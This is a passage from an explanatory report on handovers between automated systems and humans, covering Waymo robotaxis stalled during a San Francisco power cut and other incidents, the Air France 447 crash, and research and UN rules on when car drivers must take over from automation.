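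City dispatchers made 31 calls to Waymo's hotline for emergency services and spent more than two and a half hours on the line, mostly on hold. One call lasted 53 minutes. Waymo told the supervisors that the surge in requests from the cars had also slowed its answers on the hotline. The overload therefore delayed the city's reports of the problems it was causing. Reports peaked between 6 and 8 p.m., after Waymo had suspended the service, because stopping new rides did not clear the cars already on the road.

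Waiting at a junction may be a reasonable safe state for a single car that needs a remote operator's help, because it protects the passengers and usually lasts only seconds. When many cars wait for minutes at a time, it is no longer safe for people who need an ambulance. Philip Koopman, an expert on self-driving safety quoted by Fortune (2025), called the event an "operational management failure" and saw no sign of a software failure in the cars.

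### Why staffing for a normal day was not enough

An example with invented numbers shows how quickly such a system can become overloaded. Suppose a company has 600 cars on the road and each sends one request an hour, which makes ten requests a minute. Each answer takes 30 seconds, so ten workers can handle 20 requests a minute, twice the average demand. If the cars run into trouble independently of one another, a standard queueing model predicts that only about 4 per cent of requests have to wait for a worker, and those wait six seconds on average.

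Now the power fails, and each moving car meets a dark light that it wants to ask about every ten minutes. The fleet starts to send 60 requests a minute, three times what the workers can answer. After ten minutes, about 250 cars are waiting. The queue stops growing eventually, because a waiting car sends no new requests. At that point

cars = answers per minute × (minutes driving + minutes waiting)

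600 = 20 × (10 + W), so W = 20

Each car drives for 10 minutes and then waits for 20, so at any moment 200 cars are moving and 400 are standing at junctions. If the confusion on the streets also lengthens each answer from 30 seconds to a minute, the wait rises to 50 minutes.

Normal staffing relies on cars needing help at different times, but a power cut gives them all the same problem at once. Doubling the staff to 20 would still leave a five-minute wait and 200 stopped cars. If the cars instead crossed four out of five of the failed traffic lights without asking for help, requests would fall to 12 a minute, which the original ten workers could handle.

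Each agent in RTE's grid competition had its own attention budget, but Waymo's cars all drew on the same group of workers, and a car deciding whether to ask for help did not have to consider how many others were asking. Bryant Walker Smith observed in a piece published by Stanford CIS, a law school centre, that some of the stopped robotaxis were blocking others, so workers might have had to free them in a particular order. That is difficult if the system treats each car's request separately.

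Waymo's main change was to reduce the number of requests. It can now mark a region as having a power cut, which lets cars there cross dark traffic lights without asking for help, as Jain explained in Wang (2026), *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage*. An internal alert also warns the company when requests about dark lights suddenly increase. Waymo gave its hotline staff more training and introduced a system for handling the most urgent problems first, but it would not tell the supervisors when it would increase its capacity.

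This change makes sense if the cars were already good at crossing dark junctions and the human check added little. The 7,000 crossings are some evidence of that, but a person had confirmed some of them, so they don't fully show how well the cars perform alone. The change also addresses only one cause of requests for help. After an earthquake, cars might request help with rubble, closed bridges or people in the road, and nobody can program a response to every such situation in advance. SFMTA wants regulators to require companies to have emergency plans that scale with fleet size and to test them in exercises with the city.

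### Austin: a wrong answer about a school bus

In Texas, drivers in both directions must stop for a school bus showing its stop signals on a road like East Oltorf Street in Austin. Waymo's cars had repeatedly failed to do so, and in December 2025 the company recalled 3,067 of them for a software update. In January 2026, a Waymo car stopped correctly but then drove on because of a remote worker's answer. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) gives a preliminary account of the incident.

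At about 7:55 a.m. on 12 January, a school bus was picking up children with its red lights flashing and two stop arms extended. An empty Waymo car coming the other way was the first vehicle to stop. Three other cars passed the bus. The Waymo car sent remote assistance the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" A fourth car passed before a worker in Novi, Michigan, answered "No". The Waymo car then passed the bus while the stop arms were still out, and the driver behind followed. Nobody was hurt.

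The NTSB's account does not describe what the worker saw on the screen. If the images were unclear, the remedy might be better cameras; if they were out of date, fresher images; and if the worker misread a clear picture, more training. Markey's office asked whether the worker had an American driving licence. The worker was in Michigan, so Waymo's use of staff in the Philippines does not explain this error.

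All seven companies assured Markey that their cars would ignore dangerous advice, but his office considers the Austin case a reason to doubt this. The assurance is more convincing when the car's sensors can detect the danger, as when a cyclist enters a path that a worker has suggested. In Austin, the car asked for a fact that it could not confidently establish itself, so it had nothing to check the answer against except its own earlier, uncertain assessment.

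A wrong "no" from the worker could have killed a child, whereas a wrong "yes" would have kept an empty car waiting for perhaps another minute. A safer design might keep the car stopped for as long as its cameras detect anything like an extended stop arm, whatever the worker answers. A second worker could also help, though less if both look at the same poor image. Either measure would cause some unnecessary waiting, and requiring two answers would double the work during a power cut.

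Five human drivers also passed the bus, so it would be unfair to compare the remote worker with a perfect driver. But the car had already done the right thing before it asked for help, and without remote assistance it might have stayed where it was. The NTSB had not determined a probable cause when it published this account in March 2026. Talk1370's *NTSB investigating another event involving a Waymo vehicle* reports that the agency later began investigating another case, from 25 March.

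### Closed freeway lanes and police hand signals

Waymo's remote workers respond to requests from the cars rather than watching them continuously, so they can help only when a car detects that it has a problem.

On 18 May 2026, seven Waymo cars drove between cones into freeway lanes under construction in the San Francisco Bay Area. InsideEVs' *Waymo Just Recalled A Bunch Of Robotaxis* quotes the company's explanation that the software had given too much priority to avoiding other hazards, had failed to recognise the construction zone, or both. Waymo restricted freeway driving and issued a recall. On 5 November, three of its cars entered another construction closure on US Route 101. A day later, a Waymo car tried to pass California Highway Patrol vehicles that were deliberately slowing traffic on another freeway.

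California's Department of Motor Vehicles banned Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways on 11 November, calling them an "imminent hazard". Associated Press' *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways* (2026) reports that the ban will last until the company shows it has corrected the problem. Waymo said the incidents in construction zones had caused no collisions or injuries. It also paused freeway driving in its other markets, but its cars still operate on ordinary streets.

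On 19 November, Waymo filed two recalls, one for closed freeway lanes and one for junctions where a person directs traffic. Rivers (2026) reports in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* that they cover all 4,488 of its driverless vehicles. At some junctions, the cars had moved off when police signalled them to stay stopped. Hogan, in *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis*, points out that police officers often replace the normal rules of the road with improvised ones, and that people usually work out what an officer wants even in situations they have never seen before.

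The published accounts do not mention whether any of these cars requested help. If a car fails to recognise a construction zone, the zone will not trigger a request. In that case, more remote staff or faster answers would not have helped. An outside monitor might have, such as one that compares every car's route with a live map of closures, provided the authorities keep the map up to date.

The recall over hand signals is also relevant to the change Waymo made after the power cut. Police had to direct traffic at some of the dark junctions during that outage, and a car that crosses without asking a remote worker must be able to notice the officer and obey. The reports don't link the recall to the change, but a company that removes a human check needs to test for everything the person might have noticed, including things the car never asked about.

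### Proposed rules and the safety record

The United States has no federal standards for remote assistance. Markey has called for a federal investigation and is working on a bill. New California rules let the Department of Motor Vehicles restrict a company's fleet size, locations and speeds when safety requires it, according to the department's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit*. State law also requires companies to answer emergency services within 30 seconds, as supervisor Bilal Mahmood noted when he heard about the call of nearly an hour.

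A California bill, SB 1246, proposed a fixed staffing ratio. An analysis for the California Legislature describes a version with at least one remote worker for every three robotaxis, and a later analysis gives one for every five. The workers would have to be in the United States and hold a California driving licence. In the invented example above, one worker for every five cars would mean 120 workers. Just over 30 were needed to keep the queue from growing during the power cut, and only five are busy on average on a normal day. The ratio would protect against a surge, but the company would have to pay many people to wait. It could get much of the same protection from reserve staff who can start within minutes, and from cars that ask for help less often when the same problem affects them all.

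The robotaxis that had these failures crash much less often than human drivers do. Over its first 127 million driverless miles, Waymo had 90 per cent fewer crashes causing serious injury or death than human drivers in the same areas, according to its letter to Markey. A spokesman put the reduction in serious crashes in San Francisco at 88 per cent. The comparison covers both the cars and their remote staff, so it is evidence that the whole arrangement works well on ordinary days. It is also a strong reason not to respond to these failures by putting human drivers back in every car.

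Crash statistics, however, omit the delayed ambulance, as well as the school bus incident, because in that case the car hit nobody. Averages per mile are also a poor guide to rare events that stop many cars together. The number of stopped cars can grow with the fleet even if the company hires staff at the same rate. If the example had 1,200 cars and 20 workers, each car would still wait 20 minutes, but 800 cars would be stopped at junctions instead of 400.

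## Air France 447: the autopilot disconnects and the crew must fly

An airliner in cruise can't stop and wait for help, as a robotaxi usually can, so a pilot has to take over immediately when the autopilot disconnects. On 1 June 2009, Air France 447, an Airbus A330 flying from Rio de Janeiro to Paris, was at 35,000 feet over the Atlantic when its autopilot disconnected. One of the pilots took control at once. The aircraft was stalling in less than a minute, and it hit the sea 4 minutes and 23 seconds after the disconnection, killing all 228 people on board.

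Search teams recovered the flight recorders from the seabed 23 months after the crash. The recordings are the basis of the *Final Report On the accident on 1st June 2009* (2012) by the BEA, France's air accident investigation authority. The captain had left the cockpit for a rest about eight minutes before the autopilot disconnected. The pilot flying was a 32-year-old co-pilot with 2,936 flying hours. The pilot monitoring, whose job was to watch the instruments and deal with failures, was a 37-year-old co-pilot with 6,547 hours.

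### How ice disconnected the autopilot

An airliner measures its speed with Pitot probes, small tubes that face into the oncoming air. The pressure in the tube is higher than the pressure around the aircraft, and computers calculate the speed from the difference. If ice crystals block the tube, the measured difference shrinks and the displayed speed drops sharply. On flight 447, the speed on the left display fell from about 275 knots to 60, although the aircraft had hardly slowed. The pressure difference is roughly proportional to the square of the speed, so the measured difference had fallen to (60/275)², or about 5 per cent, of its true value.

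The A330 has three speed-measuring systems, and its flight-control computers normally use the middle value. They discard a value that differs too much from the other two, and if the remaining two then disagree, they discard those as well. A separate check, designed to detect the icing of several probes, triggers if the speed in use falls by more than 30 knots in one second. It triggered on flight 447, so the computers had identified the type of fault quite specifically.

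An alarm signaled that the autopilot had disconnected, and a message screen then listed further consequences of the fault, such as the loss of automatic thrust and a change in the flight controls. No message stated that the speed readings were unreliable. The screen showed a maximum speed but no minimum, which could have led the crew to think that the main danger was flying too fast.

Even so, the pilots knew the most important fact within about 11 seconds, when the monitoring pilot said they had lost the speed readings. Airbus had a procedure for this, but neither pilot called for it. The pilots were to switch off the remaining automatic guidance and set a fixed nose angle and thrust from memory, which would keep the aircraft at a safe speed without a speed reading. The nose angle display they needed for this still worked.

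The aircraft had also become easier to stall. A wing stalls when it meets the air at too steep an angle, called the angle of attack, and loses much of its lift. In the A330's normal control mode, the computers limit this angle, so the aircraft cannot stall even if the pilot pulls the stick fully back. This protection needs reliable speed data, and the computers switched it off when they rejected the speeds, just as the flying pilot took over. Sideways movements of the stick now also moved the control surfaces directly, which made the aircraft roll in a way that was unfamiliar to him.

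### Forty-six seconds to the stall warning

A gust rolled the aircraft 8 degrees to the right in the two seconds after the disconnection. The flying pilot corrected with large sideways movements of his sidestick, which kept the wings rocking. He also pulled the nose up, reaching 11 degrees within ten seconds, compared with about 2.5 degrees in cruise. The blocked probes had also made the altitude on his display drop by about 330 feet, so he may have been trying to regain height that the aircraft had never lost.

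The aircraft climbed at up to 7,000 feet a minute. At that altitude the engines cannot sustain such a climb, so the aircraft gains height at the expense of speed. Ignoring thrust and drag,

v₂ = √(v₁² − 2gh)

where v₁ and v₂ are the speeds before and after the climb, h is the height gained and g is the acceleration due to gravity. An A330 in cruise moves through the air at about 237 metres a second, or 461 knots (the speed display reads lower in thin air). A climb of 2,000 feet, or 610 metres, reduces this to about 210 metres a second, a loss of roughly 50 knots. The recorder shows a similar loss by the time the aircraft had reached 37,000 feet.

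The pilots could therefore have inferred from the nose angle and the altitude that they were losing speed. The monitoring pilot noticed the climb and told his colleague several times to descend. The flying pilot lowered the nose somewhat, but the aircraft kept climbing. After 31 seconds, the left display showed the correct speed again, 223 knots. The monitoring pilot switched his colleague's display, on the right, to another data source, apparently to help, but this unintentionally prolonged the false reading.

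In cruise, the angle of attack is only about 1.5 degrees below the level that triggers the stall warning, a margin of about 40 knots. The climb used up this margin, and the warning began to sound continuously 46 seconds after the autopilot disconnected.

BEA also simulated what would have happened if the pilot had left the stick alone. The aircraft would have rolled gradually to one side, but its nose angle and altitude would have changed little. Even with the probes iced, the crew would therefore have had enough time to work through the problem, provided that someone kept the wings roughly level, but the flying pilot's climb reduced that time to less than a minute. The speed reading on his side was wrong for 61 seconds at most.

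### A warning that stopped as the stall got worse

Recovering from a stall requires lowering the nose, which reduces the angle of attack. When the stall warning sounded, the flying pilot set full thrust and kept pulling back on the stick. The aircraft reached about 38,000 feet and began to fall. The warning sounded for 54 seconds, and neither pilot mentioned it.

The crew had some reason to distrust the stall warning. It had already sounded twice in the first ten seconds, each time for a second or less. Those warnings were genuine, but the iced probes cut them short. The angle of attack that triggers the warning is higher at low speed, so when all the speed values were falsely low, the computers applied the higher limit and the warning stopped. To the crew, the alarm must have seemed to come and go for no reason.

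Other signals competed with the stall warning for the crew's attention. An altitude alert had been sounding for most of the time since the autopilot disconnected. The flight director, a pair of bars on the main display that guide the pilot's steering, had disappeared when the speeds became inconsistent. Four seconds before the continuous stall warning began, it reappeared by itself, now set to a climb of 1,400 feet a minute, and its bars indicated that the nose should be slightly higher. The aircraft was also shaking. On an A330 this indicates an approaching stall, but pilots had learned to associate shaking with excessive speed as well. About 50 seconds after the warning began, the flying pilot said he had the impression they were going too fast, and reduced thrust.

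As the captain returned, 97 seconds after the disconnection, the stall warning stopped. The angle of attack had risen above 40 degrees, and the air was striking the probes at such an angle that the measured speeds fell below 60 knots. Below that speed the computers treat the angle of attack as invalid, to prevent false alarms when there is too little airflow to measure it. The warning therefore sounded only if

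angle of attack > limit, and at least one measured speed ≥ 60 knots

When the flying pilot correctly lowered the nose, the measured speed rose and the warning started again. When he mistakenly pulled back, the warning stopped. On at least two occasions, he seems to have responded to the restarted warning by pulling the nose up.

This reversal helps explain the accident, but it came too late to have caused the stall. By then the aircraft was falling at about 10,000 feet a minute, and BEA doubts that anyone but a determined crew with a clear understanding of the situation could have recovered it. The reversal probably did the most harm to the captain's diagnosis. When he returned, the aircraft was at roughly the altitude at which he had left it, and his two colleagues said they had lost control and tried everything. The nose was about 15 degrees up, the engines were close to full power and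 the aircraft was dropping fast, which together point to a stall. But the cockpit had no display of the angle of attack, and he had not seen the climb that led to the stall.

### What turned the handover into a stall

The BEA attributes the force of the pilot's first pull on the stick to the startle and emotional shock of the disconnection, made worse by turbulence, darkness and his earlier worries about the weather ahead. The BEA is much less certain why he kept pulling. Possible explanations include that his attention was fixed on the aircraft's rolling, that he was half-consciously returning to the crew's earlier wish to climb above the cloud, and that his mind was too occupied to make sense of the situation.

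The evidence for lack of practice is firmer, because training records document it. Neither co-pilot had trained in manual flight at high altitude. Both had practised stalls in a simulator, but at about 10,000 feet, where the margins are wider, and they knew the warning was coming. Both had also practised the procedure for unreliable speed a few months earlier, but without the stream of messages they faced on flight 447. In the previous six months, the flying pilot had logged 368 hours, with 18 take-offs and 16 landings. Assuming he flew by hand for ten minutes around each take-off and landing, he flew manually for less than 6 of those hours, all at low altitude.

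Practice at low altitude may have misled him. At one point he was holding the nose up at about 12 degrees with full thrust, which resembles the response to a stall warning just after take-off. The engines have power to spare near the ground but not at 37,000 feet.

Coordination also broke down. The flying pilot never said what height or nose angle he was aiming for, and the monitoring pilot told him to descend without giving a target. The two sidesticks on an A330 move independently, so the monitoring pilot could not easily see how hard his colleague was pulling. The captain had left without formally naming his deputy, so the less experienced co-pilot was only implicitly in charge, and the other gradually took the lead. When the monitoring pilot took control, his colleague took it back almost immediately, and neither announced the change.

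### Crews who had the same fault and recovered

BEA investigators asked whether another crew would have behaved in the same way, and partly answered this by examining 13 earlier incidents in which an A330 or the similar A340 had lost reliable speed readings in cruise. The autopilot disconnected every time, and in one case the speed remained invalid for 3 minutes and 20 seconds. All 13 crews kept control and later re-engaged the automation. Their altitude generally varied by no more than about 1,000 feet, apart from deliberate descents.

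These crews succeeded, although the recordings and their own accounts show no sign that any of them applied the procedure. Four of the 13 did not identify the problem as unreliable speed. Stall warnings sounded in nine cases, and many crews considered them inconsistent with the situation. Most crews held the nose angle steady or descended a little. Pilots therefore did not need a correct diagnosis as long as they did very little.

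A 2003 incident on a TAM flight is an even closer comparison. After at least two probes iced up, both pilots pulled back on their sticks, one of them all the way, and the nose rose to 13 degrees. The stall warning sounded several times, and each time they pushed the nose down hard. The ride was violent, but the altitude varied by less than 600 feet. The TAM crew made the same kind of startled first movement as the pilot of flight 447, but they survived because they lowered the nose when the stall warning sounded.

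An abrupt handover thus explains the first few seconds of the accident much better than the next forty. It created the conditions for a loss of control, but most crews who faced such a fault avoided one. It is harder to estimate how many crews would do so. The investigators also compared crew statements from 15 further incidents, which brings the total to 28 recoveries. If one crew in 20 lost control after such a fault, there would still be a 24 per cent chance (0.95²⁸) of 28 recoveries in a row, so the good record before 2009 was compatible with a failure rate that no airline would accept.

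Airbus, Air France and the regulators knew that the probes could ice up. They had judged the risk acceptable partly because a procedure existed, without noticing that crews in real incidents usually failed to use it. A nuclear regulator would have wanted evidence from timed trials that crews could carry out such a procedure. Air France had begun replacing the probes with a newer model, and fitted them to the first aircraft two days before the accident.

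### What surprise does to trained pilots

Researchers distinguish startle, a brief reflex caused by something sudden such as a loud alarm, from surprise, which arises when events do not match what a person expects. Surprise can last much longer because it ends only when the person finds an explanation that fits.

In *The Effectiveness of Airline Pilot Training for Abnormal Events* (2013), Casner, Geven and Williams tested 18 airline pilots on three emergencies from their regular training, including a stall. The pilots responded appropriately and much alike when the emergencies came in the familiar way, but less appropriately and with wide variation when they came unexpectedly. Landman and colleagues found a similar effect in *The Influence of Surprise on Upset Recovery Performance in Airline Pilots* (2017), in which 20 pilots recovered from stalls in a moving simulator. All had practised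 beforehand, but more of them had trouble following the recovery steps when the stall was a surprise. A pilot who passes a predictable test may therefore have shown that they can perform the response, but not that they would recognise when to use it.

Training can reduce this problem. In another experiment by Landman and colleagues (2018), ten pilots practised control failures in a varied and unpredictable order, while ten others practised the same failures in a predictable order. The first group took longer to identify the failures during training but did better in a surprise test. The groups were small, and because the test came soon after the training, the experiment does not show how long the benefit lasts.

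In *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit* (2014), Casner and colleagues had 16 airline pilots fly a Boeing 747 simulator with varying amounts of automation. Most could still scan the instruments and control the aircraft by hand, even if they rarely practised, although Bainbridge had expected manual skill to fade without use. The pilots had more trouble with the thinking that manual flight requires, such as keeping track of their position without a map display and recognising failed instruments. Those whose thoughts wandered more while the automation was flying did worse at these tasks.

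Some pilots' hand control does suffer, however. For *Flying the Needles* (2016), Haslbeck and Hoermann had 126 randomly selected airline pilots fly a precise landing approach by hand. Long-haul pilots, who make few landings, were less accurate than short-haul pilots, and recent practice predicted accuracy better than total experience did. Flying hours are therefore a poor measure of readiness to take over. The crew of flight 447 seem to have lacked skill in both hand control and diagnosis. The flying pilot handled the stick too roughly, and none of the three pilots worked out that the aircraft had stalled.

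### New training rules and a manslaughter verdict

Regulators have since made upset prevention and recovery training compulsory, which teaches pilots to avoid and recover from stalls and extreme attitudes. In 2013 the US Federal Aviation Administration gave airlines until March 2019 to train pilots in full stalls and in manual flight without reliable speed readings. European airlines have had to provide recovery training since 2016, and since the end of 2019 new airline pilots have also had to complete a course that includes at least three hours in a real aeroplane. Standard stall training used to emphasise full power and losing as little height as possible, but pilots now learn to lower the nose first and accept the loss of height.

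These rules address the gaps in the crew's training fairly directly. Their effect on safety is harder to measure because airliners rarely stall. The experiments suggest the training could lose much of its value if pilots know which exercise comes next.

Some in the industry want to leave one pilot alone at the controls during cruise while the other rests. A study for the European regulator EASA concluded in 2025 that, with current cockpits, nobody could sufficiently show this to be as safe as flying with two. Flight 447 illustrates one difficulty with relying on a resting pilot for help. The monitoring pilot noticed the climb within half a minute, while the captain, who had been resting, needed more than a minute and a half to return and then could not reconstruct what had happened.

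In May 2026, a Paris appeals court convicted Airbus and Air France of involuntary manslaughter and fined each €225,000, the maximum. The court found the companies "solely and entirely responsible", according to AFP's *Air France, Airbus convicted of manslaughter in 2009 Paris-Rio crash* (2026). Claims Journal's *Airbus, Air France Found Guilty in 2009 Rio-Paris Crash* (2026) reports that a lower court had acquitted them in 2023 because it found imprudence but no certain causal link to the crash. Airbus planned to appeal the conviction, according to Al Jazeera's *French court finds Airbus, Air France guilty of manslaughter in 2009 crash* (2026). The verdict concerns legal guilt, which BEA did not try to assign, and adds no new evidence about the pilots' actions. But it means that a manufacturer and an airline can be held fully responsible in law for an accident in which a person had taken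 over and made the decisive errors.

### An experiment on when to alert the pilot

The crew of flight 447 had no warning before the autopilot disconnected. Eraslan, Yildiz and Annaswamy (2020), in *Shared Control Between Pilots and Autopilots*, tested whether the timing of an alert affects how well a person takes over. Their timing rule uses "capacity for manoeuvre", which is roughly how much of their range the aircraft's controls have left. For a single control,

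c(t) = 1 − |u(t)| / u_max

where u is the current control input and u_max is its limit. A control in its neutral position has a capacity of 1, and one that can move no further has a capacity of 0. An autopilot that struggles with a fault will often push its controls towards their limits, so the capacity can reveal a problem while the aircraft is still on course.

The alert depends on how fast the capacity changes. The researchers first ran simulations to find the average rate of change, μ, and its standard deviation, σ. The alert is due when

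|rate of change − μ| / 3σ ≥ 1

after some smoothing, or in other words when the capacity changes unusually fast.

Fifteen people with an average age of 23 took part, one of them a pilot. They used a joystick at a desktop computer to keep a blue ball, which represented the aircraft's nose, inside a moving circle. An autopilot did this at first. After 50 seconds, the simulated aircraft suddenly became sluggish and began to respond 0.2 seconds late. A sound signaled when the participant should take over. It came either at the moment of the fault ("exact"), 1.1 seconds later, when the capacity rule triggered ("margin-based"), or 5.5 seconds later ("late").

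| Alert | Seconds after the fault | Tracking error (standard error) | Increase in error around the fault |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact | 0 | 354 (15) | 82 |
| Margin-based | 1.1 | 348 (14) | 26 |
| Late | 5.5 | 383 (16) | 216 |
| No takeover | – | 478 | – |

The tracking error measures the ball's distance from its target between the fault and the end of the run. Every kind of takeover led to a smaller error than leaving the autopilot in control. The margin-based and exact alerts led to practically the same error. The late alert led to a larger one, but the standard errors are large enough that the 35-point difference could be partly chance.

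The last column compares the ten seconds after the fault with the ten seconds before it, to measure how smooth the transfer was. The margin-based alert looks much the best on this measure. However, participants took about a second to respond, so with the late alert the failing autopilot was still in control for more than six of those ten seconds. The late alert's poor score is therefore partly due to the autopilot's errors rather than a clumsy takeover. This cannot explain why the margin-based alert scored better than the exact one, since the margin-based alert left the autopilot in control for a second longer. Eraslan and colleagues conclude that a takeover immediately after a fault may be unnecessary.

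The margin-based alert had no clear advantage when the fault was milder. Only three people took part in that version, with alerts after 0, 6.2 and 10 seconds. The margin-based alert again led to the smallest tracking error, but the late alert scored slightly better on smoothness, and the differences were too small to mean much.

With the published settings, the formula gives an overall capacity score of at most 1.33, but the reported scores are between about 7 and 9, so they must be on another scale. The autopilot had the highest capacity of all in the run where it tracked worst, because it was not using its controls enough to correct the error. High remaining capacity can therefore be a sign that a controller is failing to respond.

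The participants knew that they would have to take over, and they had one simple task, shown on the screen. The experiment measures how quickly people notice a signal and act when they have little to understand or decide. The pilot flying Air France 447 also took control within seconds, but he had trouble understanding the situation and deciding what to do.

An alert based on control capacity would probably not have helped him. Ice in the speed sensors does not push the controls towards their limits, and before the disconnection the autopilot was easily handling light turbulence. The method suits faults that a controller masks by using more of its control capacity, as on the China Airlines flight of 1985, where the autopilot kept compensating for a failed engine. A display of the shrinking capacity might have alerted that crew while the aircraft was still flying level.

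Eraslan and colleagues also tested an arrangement in which the human did not take over. In a simulated F-16 fighter whose controls lost most of their effect, an adaptive autopilot kept flying while the participant set a number between 1 and 20. A higher number kept the controls further from their limits but made the aircraft follow its planned path less closely. The researchers report smaller tracking errors and more remaining control capacity when people helped the autopilot this way, though they did not compare the arrangement with a full takeover. A sound and a coloured line on the screen showed participants when the fault occurred and how severe it was, an advantage the crew of flight 447 lacked.

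## Cars that ask the driver to take over within ten seconds

A car with conditional automation does all the driving under certain conditions, such as on a motorway in good weather. The driver may look away from the road but must stay awake, stay in the seat and take over on request. The driver could therefore be watching a film when the takeover request comes, whereas the pilots of Air France 447 had their instruments in front of them when the autopilot disconnected.

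Engineers classify these cars as level 3. The car steers and brakes, and drivers are told they can ignore the road until it asks them to take over. At level 2, or driver assistance, the car also steers and brakes, but the driver has to watch the road the whole time. At level 4, which includes robotaxis, the car must reach a safe state even if nobody takes over. Level 3 relies on ordinary drivers to take over when asked, although most of them have never practised it.

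### What the UN rule requires

The main international rule for such cars is *UN Regulation No. 157* (2023), which covers systems that keep a car in its lane without the driver's help. The United Nations lists 57 parties to the regulation. The first version took effect in January 2021 and limited the systems to 60 km/h. Since 2023 the regulation has allowed speeds of up to 130 km/h, but a system may exceed 60 km/h only if it can change lanes while bringing the car to a safe stop. The road must have a physical barrier between the two directions of traffic and be closed to pedestrians and cyclists.

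The regulation calls the takeover request a transition demand, and its timing depends on the reason for it. A planned event is one the system knows about in advance, such as the motorway exit on the driver's route. The request must come early enough for the car to stop before the event if the driver never responds. The car waits at least ten seconds and then brakes at no more than about 4 m/s², so the distance it needs is at least

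distance = 10v + v²/(2 × 4)

where v is the speed in metres per second. At 130 km/h this comes to 361 + 163 = 524 metres, and at 60 km/h to about 200 metres.

An unplanned event is one the system cannot know about in advance, such as roadworks, bad weather, missing lane markings or a load falling from a truck. The system must ask the driver to take over as soon as it detects the event.

| Time since the request | What happens |
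|---|---|
| 0 seconds | The driver gets a visual warning together with a sound or a vibration. Films and other entertainment on the car's screens stop. The car keeps driving and may slow down. |
| 4 seconds at the latest | The warning becomes stronger and includes something the driver can feel, such as a vibration or a short jerk of the brakes. |
| 10 seconds at the earliest | The car switches on its hazard lights and begins to stop. |
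| After the stop | The system switches itself off. The car will not move again until someone drives it. |

The stop is called a minimum risk manoeuvre. The car should stop in the lowest-risk place it can reach, such as the hard shoulder. If it cannot change lanes, it stops in its own lane.

A fault such as the loss of a single sensor triggers an immediate takeover request, and the driver has the usual ten seconds to respond. After a severe failure, for instance of the power supply or the brakes, the car may begin to stop at once. If a collision is imminent, the car must brake or swerve by itself, and it may ignore the driver's attempt to switch the system off until the danger has passed. The regulation defines a collision as imminent if avoiding it would require braking of at least 5 m/s². A collision a second or two away, as in Tempe, Arizona, in 2018, leaves no time for a handover.

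The ten seconds are therefore how long the car waits before it begins to stop, which can differ from the time available before harm. Suppose a car at 130 km/h detects a fallen load 200 metres ahead, which it will reach in 5.5 seconds. The regulation requires the system to keep driving during the takeover request and to stop for a blocked lane. Braking at 3.3 m/s² from the moment of detection would stop the car in time, so the handover is safe in this case even if the driver does not respond.

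This protection is weakest after a severe failure, when the driver is most likely to be needed but is guaranteed the least time. The regulation allows for the possibility that the system may then no longer meet its requirements, and requires only that it aim for a safe transfer to the driver.

A broader regulation may replace Regulation 157 for some lane-keeping systems. In June 2026 a UN forum approved rules for automated driving systems in general, according to UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026). The United Nations (2026) circulated the draft with a six-month period for objections, so it could take effect in 2027. GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R157* (2026) lists a proposal to exempt lane-keeping systems from Regulation 157 if they are already approved under the new rules.

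### How the car checks that the driver is available

A takeover request works only if the driver is awake and in the driver's seat. The car must therefore issue one if the driver leaves the seat for more than a second or unbuckles the seat belt. It must also look for signs that the driver is available, such as blinking, open eyes, deliberate head movements or use of the controls. If it has detected fewer than two of these signs in the last 30 seconds, it must warn the driver, then issue a takeover request if the driver does not react within 15 seconds.

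These delays add up if a driver suddenly loses consciousness. The monitor may need 30 seconds to notice, the warning can last 15 seconds and the takeover request lasts at least another ten. The car might therefore start to stop 55 seconds after the driver passed out, having travelled about two kilometres at 130 km/h. This is acceptable as long as the automation is working normally. If a severe failure happens during that time, neither the driver nor the system may be able to control the car.

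The monitor also cannot measure how absorbed a driver is. Someone engrossed in a film still blinks and moves their head, so they pass the test. They should pass, because the system allows drivers to watch films, but the result does not show how long they would need to return to driving.

### How quickly drivers respond

Researchers have mostly studied these takeovers in driving simulators. Liang, Calvert and van Lint (2026) reviewed 100 articles on the subject in *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions*. They define takeover time as the time from the request to the driver's first conscious action, which researchers usually identify by a clear turn of the steering wheel or a press on the brake.

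The main meta-analysis, by Zhang and colleagues (2019), combined 129 studies. Liang and colleagues report that its 520 cases had an average takeover time of 2.72 seconds, but the averages for individual cases ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds. Takeover time therefore depends heavily on the conditions.

One experiment from the review, by Körber and colleagues (2016), measured the effects of traffic, age and a phone conversation on takeover time. The table gives the average in seconds, with the standard deviation in brackets.

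| Drivers | Light traffic | Medium traffic | Dense traffic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Younger, no other task | 2.58 (0.97) | 3.32 (1.44) | 3.52 (1.17) |
| Younger, on the phone | 2.76 (0.88) | 3.70 (0.97) | 3.66 (1.24) |
| Older, no other task | 2.41 (1.00) | 3.41 (1.34) | 3.41 (1.39) |
| Older, on the phone | 2.62 (1.29) | 3.25 (1.41) | 3.56 (1.10) |

Drivers took about a second longer in dense traffic than in light traffic, probably because they had to check the neighbouring lane before acting. The phone conversation added less than 0.4 seconds, and older drivers in medium traffic were slightly faster with it. Older drivers were about as fast as younger ones. In another experiment, by Li and colleagues (2018), drivers had been reading, and the older ones took 4.33 seconds against 3.61 for the younger ones. The effect of age remains unclear because the two experiments also differed in task and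 urgency.

A conversation leaves the eyes free, which may be why it had so little effect. Zhang and colleagues found that drivers took over more slowly when they had been looking at something else or holding a device, and faster when they had already experienced a takeover in the same experiment. This is a reason to treat laboratory averages with caution, since participants often take over several times in an hour and know another request is coming. A car owner might not receive an urgent request for months. The airline pilots in the previous section also performed worse when an emergency surprised them.

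Drivers also take over more slowly when they have more time. In an experiment by Gold and colleagues (2013), drivers took an average of 2.10 seconds to take over when the obstacle was 5 seconds away and 2.89 seconds when it was 7 seconds away. Wu and colleagues (2024) gave drivers 3, 7, 11 or 15 seconds, and the drivers took an average of 2.07, 2.98, 3.47 and 3.08 seconds respectively. A quick takeover in an urgent test may therefore mean that drivers hurried, not that they were ready.

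Test drivers on real roads took over much faster. Liang and colleagues calculate an average of 1.14 seconds from 1,143 takeovers reported by four manufacturers. These drivers' job was to watch the road, so the average is weak evidence of how quickly someone reading a book would take over. In a simulator study by Eriksson and Stanton (2017), drivers under no time pressure took between about 2 and 26 seconds.

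### Why the average hides the slow drivers

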